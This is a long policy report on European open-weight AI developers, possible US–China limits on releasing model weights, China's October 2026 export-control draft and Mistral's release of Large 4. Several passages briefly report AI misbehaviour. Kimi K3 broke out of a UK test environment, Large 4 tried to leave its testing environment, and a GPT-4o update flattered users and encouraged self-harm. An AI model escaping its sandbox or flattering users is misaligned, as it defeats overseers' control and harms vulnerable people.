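# European open-weight AI developers and Europe's response to limits set by the United States and China

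## Open weights, release limits and who decides in Europe

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Several European developers publish such models, including Mistral and Kyutai in France, Black Forest Labs in Germany and the Apertus project in Switzerland. The United States and China have begun to discuss the dangers of advanced AI with each other, and they could in principle agree on a release limit, a rule that stops, delays or attaches conditions to the publication of a model's weights. Europe would then face a rule that it had no part in writing. It could accept the limit, ignore it, or undercut it by publishing what the two larger powers wanted to withhold.

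As of late November 2026, neither government had announced such a limit, so the question is still hypothetical. They have agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, but President Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen in November that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Still, open weights are a plausible subject for such talks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists managing their risks as an "area of mutual interest" because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. Europe has faced broadly similar limits before, on chip-making machines, encryption software and nuclear tests, and its response then is evidence of what it might do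 now.

### Weights, servers and recall

A language model consists of a fairly short program and a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them, over trillions of words of text, until the program's output becomes useful. Anyone who has the weights, a description of the model's architecture and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer for anything.

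Developers can stop well short of that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, sorts models into seven levels of access. At the lowest level, nobody outside the company can use the model. At the next three, outsiders can use it through an app, through a programming interface (API) that lets their software send it requests, or through an interface that also lets them fine-tune it, which means training it further for a particular purpose. At all four levels, the weights stay on the company's computers. From the fifth level up, users can download them. The two highest levels add the training data and code, and only the last, which has no restrictions on use, is fully open source. Meta's Llama models have downloadable weights but a restrictive licence, so they are open-weight but not open source.

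Hosting a model and releasing its weights differ mainly in how much control the developer keeps. Every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's machines, where the developer can check who is asking, filter the answer, close an account or replace the model overnight. The developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. Users can switch off any filter released with the weights and train the model to stop refusing requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough further training undoes any model's safeguards, so developers can at best make removing them laborious.

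A developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and went back to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it had published and which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Mistral offered its largest model, Mistral Large 4, through its API on 6 October 2026 and put the weights online on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Between those dates, Mistral could still have withdrawn the model.

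Hosting sites such as Hugging Face, where most developers post their weights, can take a published model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier to casual misusers. Determined misusers will still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Recalls under European law have the same limitation. In September 2026 a spokesman for the European Commission, the EU's executive, said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. A recall can end access to a model that runs only on its provider's servers. If the weights have been published, a recall can stop the developer from distributing them further, but it does not remove the copies on other people's disks. Release limits therefore have little effect unless they apply before publication.

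*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the tests that trigger caution should be stricter before an open release, because developers can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights, so companies that sell closed models are not the only ones making a case for caution with open weights.

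Two considerations favour open release. First, running the largest models takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Second, released weights cannot be recalled, so a hospital or ministry that holds them keeps a working model whatever its supplier, or its supplier's government, later decides. Mistral sells Large 4 on this ground, as a model that organisations can "own, customize, and control". This permanence makes open weights hard to police, but it also makes them valuable to European governments worried about dependence.

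### Training compute, and total against active parameters

A limit must specify which models it covers. One option is to set a threshold for training compute, as the EU's AI Act already does. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model (one that can do many distinct tasks) belongs in its "systemic risk" category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication.

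The Commission's guidelines for providers set out the two usual ways of estimating the total. The first multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. If an Nvidia H100 chip runs at half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second, as in one of the guidelines' examples (European Commission, 2025), 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips working for a little over three weeks.

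The other method works from the model's design:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run. The formula has a 6 because each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model processes a token and four more when training corrects the model. The Commission gives this formula for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token.

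Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which much of the network consists of parallel sub-networks called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four of them at each step, along with one shared expert. It has about 1 trillion parameters in total, of which about 52 billion are active at a time, according to news.at.

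Suppose a developer trains a model with 1 trillion total and 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. Using total parameters in the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, twelve times the Act's threshold, while using active parameters gives 6 × 5 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below it. The second figure is the better estimate because inactive experts perform no computation. The final figure may be higher, since the Commission counts cumulative compute for systemic risk, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic training data. Another 4 × 10^24 FLOP spent on these would bring the model to the threshold.

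A model's parameter count does not determine whether it falls under the systemic-risk rules. It is a better guide to who can use the weights, because all the weights of a trillion-parameter model have to be in memory even if most are idle at any moment. At one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, and Mistral's own examples for Large 4 run on eight graphics processors. Limits based on compute, parameter count or tested capabilities would each cover different models.

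### Accepting, ignoring and undercutting a limit

Europe accepts a limit if it adopts an equivalent one, in law or in practice. Acceptance in law takes the form of a text, such as a Commission decision or a national licensing rule that sets the same threshold as the United States and China. Acceptance in practice is harder to see. A developer that has finished a model above the threshold withholds the weights, or publishes them only after the tests that the limit prescribes. This alone proves little, because companies also withhold weights to sell access. There must also be evidence that the developer acted because of the limit, such as a public statement, a government request, or the cancellation of a promised release once the limit came into force.

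Ignoring a limit means that Europe keeps its own rules and its developers release what they would have released anyway. The evidence for this is that Europe adopts no new rule and its developers release the same kinds of models at the same pace as before. These releases make nothing available that the limit was meant to withhold, either because the European models fall below the limit or because equally capable models are already free to download.

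A European release undercuts the limit if it makes openly available what the limit was meant to withhold. This happens when, on the day of publication, the model is above the limit's threshold and no downloadable model from elsewhere can do the same things. The company's motive doesn't matter, so a company that publishes on its usual schedule, without considering Washington or Beijing, undercuts the limit just as much as one that means to defy it.

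A limit might bar the publication of any model scoring above 60 on an agreed test when the best downloadable model scores 55. A European laboratory would ignore the limit by publishing a model that scores 50, and undercut it by publishing one that scores 62. If the laboratory withheld the second model because its government had copied the rule, Europe would have accepted the limit.

The comparison depends on what other developers have published, which can change without any decision in Europe. According to news.at, Mistral's own documentation places Chinese open models ahead of Large 4 on a widely used index of model performance. While Chinese models lead, a European release adds little to what is already available. If a limit stopped new Chinese releases, European developers might catch up with the older Chinese models, and continuing to release models as before would then undercut the limit.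 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns against relying too heavily on such comparisons, because a series of releases can add up to a large increase in risk even if each one looks acceptable compared with the last.

### Who decides

No single body can decide Europe's response, but the Commission comes closest under the AI Act. *Article 88*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives it "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most other AI systems. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests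 for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

These powers exist to enforce the AI Act, and an agreement between two foreign governments would add nothing to them. To stop a release, the Commission would have to find grounds in the Act's provisions on systemic risk. It might also prefer joining an agreement to following one made by others. Uuk (2026) wrote in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in November that Brussels "eyes a global AI deal after the US midterms". However, the member states' ministers, meeting in the Council, would have to approve any treaty before the EU could sign it.

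Export controls work differently, because national authorities grant or refuse the licences. An EU regulation sets a common list of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses, but a government may add its own controls on grounds of public security. The EU treaties also leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Germany or the Netherlands could therefore restrict the export of certain weights even if France did not and the Commission saw no reason to act under the AI Act.

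Switzerland and the United Kingdom are outside the EU and have not adopted the Act. Their developers must comply with it when they place a model on the EU market, but neither government enforces it at home, and both run their own export licensing. Switzerland's position already matters because Apertus is a Swiss project.

European responses to the same limit could therefore differ within a single month. The Commission might ignore the limit, announcing that the AI Act is sufficient and changing nothing. One member state, under pressure from Washington, might accept it and start to require export licences for weights above the agreed line. A developer in a country that requires no licence might undercut it by publishing a model more capable than any other available for download. Only that last response would determine whether the weights are public. For the limit to hold, every European country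 with a developer able to build such a model would have to accept it, because one lawful publication anywhere in Europe would be enough to undercut it for everyone.

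## What the United States and China restrict, jointly and separately

Europe could face limits on model releases that the United States and China negotiate together or that each imposes on its own developers. By 5 December 2026, their negotiations had produced a dialogue, a planned alert channel and several spoken promises, none of which restricts the release of any model. Each government has gone further on its own. The United States cut off foreign access to two American models for some weeks in the summer, and China has drafted export controls that cover model weights.

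### The joint record, May to December 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. In May Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. Both countries worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Senate Foreign Relations Democrats welcomed plans for the talks to deal with keeping the most advanced models "out of the hands of non-state actors". A rule with that aim would have to address open weights, because anyone, including a criminal group, can download a published model. But these opposition senators were describing talks that had not yet started, and the phrase does not appear in reports of the later official statements.

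*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first session took place shortly before the Washington summit. When the summit ended on 25 September, the White House published the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Arab News' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* quotes its passage on AI. A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, would exchange views on risks and benefits and meet again by November. The governments would also have a "bilateral communication channel" for contacting each other about incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both in a one-page statement, which the Associated Press called light on details in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).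 Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel. Before the summit, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and that China did too.

The most specific American statement came on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither government has come closer in public to discussing releases with the other. An exchange of practices does not oblige anyone to test a model or hold back one that fails. It could still help the two governments set a limit later, since they would need to agree on how to measure capability before they could bar models above a certain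 level. Bessent also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide.

Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Beijing called in its readout for greater coordination to manage AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, the Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The alert channel had made little visible progress. In September the White House had said the two sides would establish it, but the Straits Times now described an agreement in principle to explore such a mechanism, with its scope and operation still unclear.

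The next day, Bessent said on American television that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes the agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese readout refers to human control in general and names no limits on military systems. It also notes that Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands, so the principle is partly old. The agreement concerns how armies use AI and does not affect who may publish a model.

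Reports that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" carry less weight because they rest on Trump's word alone, with no agreed text. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as telling NBC on 19 November that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition". On 20 November he told reporters at the White House that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us", but gave no details of their content, application or negotiating schedule, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026). Published accounts of the Chinese readout include the general call for coordination but do not mention guardrails. Trump's claim is also hard to reconcile with his rejection of "globalist regulation" at the same summit, and is best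 read as an intention to keep talking.

The next occasion for Trump and Xi to meet is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at a Trump resort near Miami. Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December that Trump said Xi would attend. Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026) lists new technologies among the summit's main themes, alongside energy security and simpler economic regulation. Trump and Xi's unfinished business is mostly trade. They have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and decide what happens to a truce that expires on 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced plans for an AI text.

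No joint text reported by 5 December mentions open weights, and none sets a threshold, a test or a licence for releasing a model.

### The June order

On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce directed Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to restrict access to its two newest models, Fable 5 for the general public and Mythos 5 for cybersecurity professionals (date from Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). According to a Reuters report of 8 July, carried by the Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the order barred foreign nationals from both models because the administration feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries might misuse American AI products.

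Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the two models for everyone, Americans included. The government lifted the controls on Fable after new safeguards were in place. As of 8 July, Mythos was available again only to some "trusted" American organisations. A European customer who had built a product on Fable lost access to the model overnight and regained it within 26 days, and no European authority had a say in either decision.

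Reuters describes the measure as an export control but does not name the provision behind it. The department's involvement and the order's wording fit that description. American export rules can treat disclosing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even inside the United States, which would explain why the order restricted users by nationality rather than location. This is an inference, and the extent of the power behind the order is unclear without its text. It doesn't follow that the department could stop a company from publishing weights.

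The order took effect so quickly because both models were hosted, and a developer can switch off a hosted model. It was addressed to a single developer and, as far as is known, set no general threshold that another company could have used to check its own model.

The most recent American step on AI models, rather than chips, is voluntary. On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed a White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of the reported milestones concerns publishing weights.

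### China's October draft

China's leaders have both encouraged open models and worried about them. In July 2026 Xi called for "open source and openness" and, in the same speech, for security and controllability. Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance the two. He reasoned that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so the releases up to then showed that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. He doubted that fear of dissidents using open models would change their minds, since the state already monitors its networks closely. He thought a cyber threat to Chinese interests was more likely to do so.

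Reuters reported on 8 July that China's Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI over the previous month to discuss restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, both closed and open. In May, a group of Chinese legal experts had proposed a tiered system. Developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while the most sensitive frontier models would be barred from public release or confined to domestic use.

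The ministry published its draft jointly with the Ministry of Science and Technology on 16 October, as Announcement 48. It would add 40 entries to a catalogue of technologies whose export China prohibits or restricts. Of the 23 AI entries, six are prohibitions and 17 are restrictions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the catalogue is based on China's Foreign Trade Law and its rules on technology trade, which are separate from its regime for dual-use goods.

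#### The three triggers

One of the restricted entries covers the core technology of large models. A model falls under it if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its training took at least 10^26 FLOP;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it has reached a "global leading" level, which means a place in the world's top ten.

The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) analysed each of the conditions. The compute threshold, 10^26 FLOP, is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act and matches those in a 2023 American executive order and California's law on frontier models, SB 53. The ministry said it had drawn on international practice. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached the threshold. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fifth of that amount. Chinese developers are short of computing power, and on 16 November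 the United States tightened its chip controls again, targeting Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in data centres abroad. The compute condition may therefore apply to very few models for a while.

The parameter condition already catches something. ChinaTalk lists four Chinese models above two trillion parameters, among them Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. The name of the Alibaba model appears to give its size, 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active for each token. Suppose that its developers trained it on 20 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration. The formula from the previous section then gives

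C ≈ 6 × 9.5 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^13 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP,

about a ninth of the compute threshold. To reach 10^26 FLOP the same model would need about 175 trillion tokens. Counting total parameters brings in large mixture-of-experts models that a compute test would miss. It's also the easiest condition to avoid, because a developer chooses the number of parameters and can stop just short of two trillion.

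The top-ten condition is the broadest and the least predictable. A note in the draft refers to public evaluations by mainstream testing organisations and large industrial platforms. The ranking may measure overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency. The draft does not name a ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree. A small model that led the world at one narrow task could qualify. A model's status could also change as competitors release better ones, so a developer might not know during training whether the finished model will need a licence.

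#### What would need a licence, and what would not

For a model that meets one of the conditions, the licence requirement covers the weights, key checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of the model), underlying source code, architecture design, and techniques for making training or operation more efficient. Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to check the entry even if they transfer only one of these items rather than the complete model.

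Other entries apply regardless of size. A model trained on what Chinese law calls "important data" would need a licence unless the data was lawfully public, or made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the developer met further conditions. Exports of models trained on the more sensitive "core data" would be banned, as would exports of tools that generate malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government systems. According to the law firm, sending the weights abroad can count as exporting the model even if the training data stays in China.

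The draft excludes technology that is already public through an open-source release or an academic paper, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). The ministry confirmed that the draft also excludes access to AI services through programming interfaces, websites and apps. A foreign company could keep sending requests to a Chinese model on a Chinese server and running any Chinese weights it had already downloaded.

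The first upload of a new model above a trigger would seem to need a licence, because the model is not yet public when its developer decides to publish it. The ministry's answer is automatic licensing for open-source releases, which the state-run newspaper Global Times, in *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), described as "immediate approval upon filing". On that account, the draft adds a filing step before open release but doesn't ban it.

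The main uncertainty is whether the step would stay a formality. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said that its practical meaning was unclear and that compliance duties could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud providers. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat the simplified procedures as already in force. Even if every filing succeeded, the ministry would learn of releases in advance and would have a procedure for stopping a particular model, which it lacks as long as companies upload weights without asking. ChinaTalk notes that the exemption for public technology also gives developers a reason to hurry, since anything they publish before the rules become final is exempt.

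#### Registration and the Manus case

One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October, and applies until the revised catalogue enters into force. Exporters must register any export of the listed technologies in advance, and must also register exports that they have begun but not completed. Registration applies when a company sells the technology abroad, when it licenses domestic technology for use abroad, when a foreign entity becomes the owner or controller of that technology, and in any other case the ministry specifies. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example of the second case. The ministry uses registration, which is not a licence, to learn what is leaving the country.

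It is unsettled whether a free upload to a public site counts as an activity that exporters must register. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open-sourcing. Akin, writing on 20 November, considered the scope of the activities that must be registered still open.

The rule on changes of ownership follows from the case of Manus, a Chinese start-up that built AI agents and had moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025 for about $2 billion. In April 2026, after a security review, China's state planning agency used its powers over investment to order Meta to unwind the purchase. Chinese authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. Under the new catalogue, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company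 had relocated. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to move to Paris or Zurich and publish its models there would face the same obstacle, at least for technology developed in China.

#### Still a draft in early December

The consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later Global Times described the controls as proposed, and the Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer article, posted on 3 December, still described the proposal as under consultation. No report of a final catalogue had appeared by 5 December. The registration duty was in force but the licence requirement was not, so the ministry could still change the triggers or the treatment of open-source releases.

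### How Chinese developers have changed their releases

Some companies have limited their releases before the text is final. Bloomberg's Ding and Anderson reported in November that Alibaba had unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, although Qwen is among the most downloaded families of open models. Tencent reduced the cyber capabilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

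These changes came after the October draft, but the draft may not have caused all of them. Developers also have a commercial motive to withhold weights, and Alibaba had kept some of its models closed before. The reductions in cyber ability are somewhat better evidence of a security motive, because a developer makes its model less useful and earns nothing directly in return. The draft was only one influence on those reductions. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 had broken out of a test environment at the British government's AI Security Institute. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

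Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared, after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations of vulnerabilities. But it already knew that controls were under discussion, because it had taken part in the ministry's meetings that summer.

A developer can reduce a model's cyber ability by leaving material on attacks out of the training data. This lasts longer than training the model to refuse, since a user has to supply the missing knowledge from elsewhere. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, called the method a good balance of cost and effectiveness but said that nothing available could remove the risk completely. Because the method lets companies keep publishing their models, a government concerned mainly about cyberattacks might allow open models weakened in this way rather than stop releases above a certain size.

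### A negotiated limit and two national controls

If the United States and China negotiated a limit, each would restrict its own developers on the understanding that the other did the same. They would need to agree on what the limit was and how to check that both respected it. They would also have a shared interest in what third countries did. European governments could then sign the agreement, copy it or reject it.

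The June order and the October draft have none of these features, and they treat foreigners' use of models over the internet in opposite ways. The United States barred foreigners from using two models this way, while China would let them use Chinese models online but require a license to transfer the weights. Each government is protecting its own technology and asks nothing of the other in return. Either can also change its policy alone, as the United States did with Fable within a month.

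Separate restrictions could still affect European users in much the same way as a treaty. If American companies kept their best models closed and Beijing began refusing licences for open releases, Europeans would stop getting the strongest new downloadable models from either country. A European laboratory that then published a stronger model would undercut both restrictions without breaching any agreement. Washington or Beijing might object, but each would have its own reasons and means of pressure, and one might not mind a release that troubled the other.

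European governments that wanted to match current practice would also have difficulty defining an equivalent limit. The only detailed thresholds are in a Chinese draft that may still change, and the American order applied to a single company and has expired. Governments would have to choose which of the two to follow or write their own rule.

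## Mistral and the release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral, based in Paris, publishes the strongest open-weight models made in Europe, so any release limit that reached Europe would probably affect it before any other European developer. In October 2026 it released its largest yet, Mistral Large 4, for anyone to download. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*, Arthur Mensch, previously at Google DeepMind, founded the company in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both former AI researchers at Meta.

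### Licences and income

Mistral has varied how openly it releases its models. Its first, Mistral 7B, came out in September 2023 under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the software. Five months later, the company kept its best model, the first Mistral Large, closed. Customers could use it through Mistral's own platform or Microsoft's Azure cloud, as Verdict's *France's Mistral AI partners with Microsoft's Azure* (2024) reported, but they couldn't download it. Large 2 followed in July 2024 with downloadable weights under a research licence, so businesses had to buy a separate licence for commercial use.

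That autumn Mistral used all three approaches within a few weeks. According to the list of models in Wikiwand's *Mistral AI*, the company released the 12-billion-parameter Pixtral under Apache 2.0, Ministral 8B under the research licence, and Ministral 3B as a proprietary product. It kept only the smallest model closed, which suggests that it chose the licences for commercial reasons rather than out of concern about misuse.

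In December 2025 Mistral returned to the Apache 2.0 licence for a family of models, including Large 3, then its most capable, with 675 billion parameters. Small 4 had the same licence in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's new Small 4 model punches above its weight*. Mistral wrote a new licence for Large 4, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Users may run the model, train it further and build it into products they sell, but a company that wants to sell access to the model as a hosted service needs a separate commercial agreement. menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4* notes that firms using the model in their own tools and providers reselling access to it should not assume that the same terms apply to both.

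The hosting clause protects the part of Mistral's business that open weights threaten most. Under Apache 2.0, any cloud company could host Large 3 without paying Mistral. Mistral earns money from its own API, from business software and computing capacity, and from adapting models to customers' data. In October it charged $1.36 per million input tokens and $4.18 per million output tokens for Large 4, with a 50% discount for the first 15 days. Its customers are in finance, manufacturing, energy and defence, and it signed an agreement with the French armed forces ministry in January 2026. Since August it has also sold access to other companies' models, starting with GLM-5.3 from Z.AI in Beijing, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

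A rule against publishing weights would leave most of these products on sale, but it would prevent Mistral from keeping a promise it makes to its customers. Pierre Stock, its vice president of science, told Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* that it is much harder to cut off access to a model once its weights are copied all over the internet. Large 3 is a small-scale example. Mistral (2025) marked it as deprecated on 31 October 2026 and directs new users to Large 4, but anyone who holds the Apache-licensed weights can keep running them.

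Mistral publishes the weights of its open models but withholds its training data and much of its training code, as Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* records. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* found no information on the data used to train that model. Competitors can therefore run and modify Mistral's open models but can't reproduce their training.

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. Samsung Electronics led the round, which Mistral describes as the largest equity round ever by a European technology company, news.at reported. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines, was already a backer. Stock told Reuters that Mistral wants to work "very deeply" with both companies. Mistral's American competitors have raised much more. OpenAI raised $122 billion early in the year, about 35 times as much, according to Alliancy's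 *Avec Mistral Large 4, Mistral AI mise sur l'open weight*. Mistral also borrowed $830 million in March 2026 to install 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips near Paris, according to IntuitionLabs' *Mistral Large 3*.

### Three weeks between the preview and the weights

On 6 October Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on its public API and announced that it would release the weights on 27 October. It monitored the public API and automatically blocked malicious requests. It also gave selected cybersecurity companies and state authorities access to a private API, so that they could test the model's cyber abilities before anyone could download it. These partners had the same model with reduced moderation and extended cyber functions, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*.

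Reduced moderation made the test more realistic, because the partners saw something close to what an attacker would have after the release.

While its partners tested the model, Mistral continued to train it with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, the result is scored and the model's weights are adjusted to improve later scores. Its engineers had built a system that generates hundreds of thousands of isolated practice environments, with problems in mathematics, programming and the search for software vulnerabilities. Three more weeks of this training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work in a command-line terminal, from 28 to 41 per cent, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). Mistral also reported large gains in defensive security. Unless Mistral kept updating the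 private version, its partners tested a weaker model than the one the public received.

It is also unclear who the official testers were. Stanciuc noted that Mistral describes its early testers only as governments and enterprises. Reports of the release name only one public body, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and they describe its role differently. Vincent Lautier of the French site mac4ever wrote in *Mistral Large 4 : 1 000 milliards de paramètres* (2026) that ENISA and the security company Orange Cyberdefense were working with the released version. news.at quotes Mistral as saying only that ENISA tests open and closed models to understand what they can do in this field. Neither account shows that ENISA examined Large 4 before 29 October.

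Governments have tested an earlier Mistral model more openly. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes a joint exercise in which national institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2. They used prompts in ten languages, more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and 40 tasks in which the model had to act on its own. The exercise was meant to improve testing methods, and it could not have delayed a release because both models were already public. The tests of Large 4 could have delayed its release, but Mistral had announced the date before they were finished, so a bad result would have forced it to break a public promise.

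Stock told Reuters that in one incident the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment. He said the company had expected this and was able to prevent it. Mistral published the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have seen similar behaviour in their most advanced models but have restricted access to the versions with the strongest cyber abilities, according to Cybernews.

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days later than planned. The model has about 1.05 trillion parameters, of which 52 billion are active for each token. Reports of the preview, including The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*, gave 49 billion active parameters. The difference may depend on whether the count includes the component that processes images. For Large 3, Mistral's headline figure of 41 billion active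 parameters included 39 billion in the language model and 2.5 billion in a separate image component. Large 4 also has an image component.

Mistral also published a version compressed to four bits per parameter, which is about 610 gigabytes and runs on four of Nvidia's data-centre processors. Others soon compressed it further. Lautier found files as small as 233 gigabytes from Unsloth, a company that prepares open models for smaller machines. Some would fit on an expensive desktop computer, but nobody had published a measurement of how much the compression reduces the model's ability.

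Some customers already use Large 4 for automated penetration testing, in which a company's own agents attack its applications to find vulnerabilities. Selected partners, including Orange Cyberdefense, get a specialised variant that Mistral does not offer to the public. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports that Mistral adjusts the variant's safeguards using data from live monitoring. Publishing the general model's weights therefore does not commit Mistral to publishing every later improvement to them.

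### Large 4 among its competitors

Artificial Analysis, which runs the same tests on models from many developers, gave the preview of Mistral Large 4 a score of 38.4 on version 4.3.2 of its Intelligence Index. OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 52.7, according to Journal du Net's *Code, finance, français, cybersécurité... On a testé Mistral Large 4*. Three Chinese open-weight models also scored higher: GLM-5.3 with 44.8, Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 43.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 39.5. The median model scored 26. Large 4 scored about the same as GPT-6 Luna, which had 38.1 and is sold by OpenAI at a much lower price.

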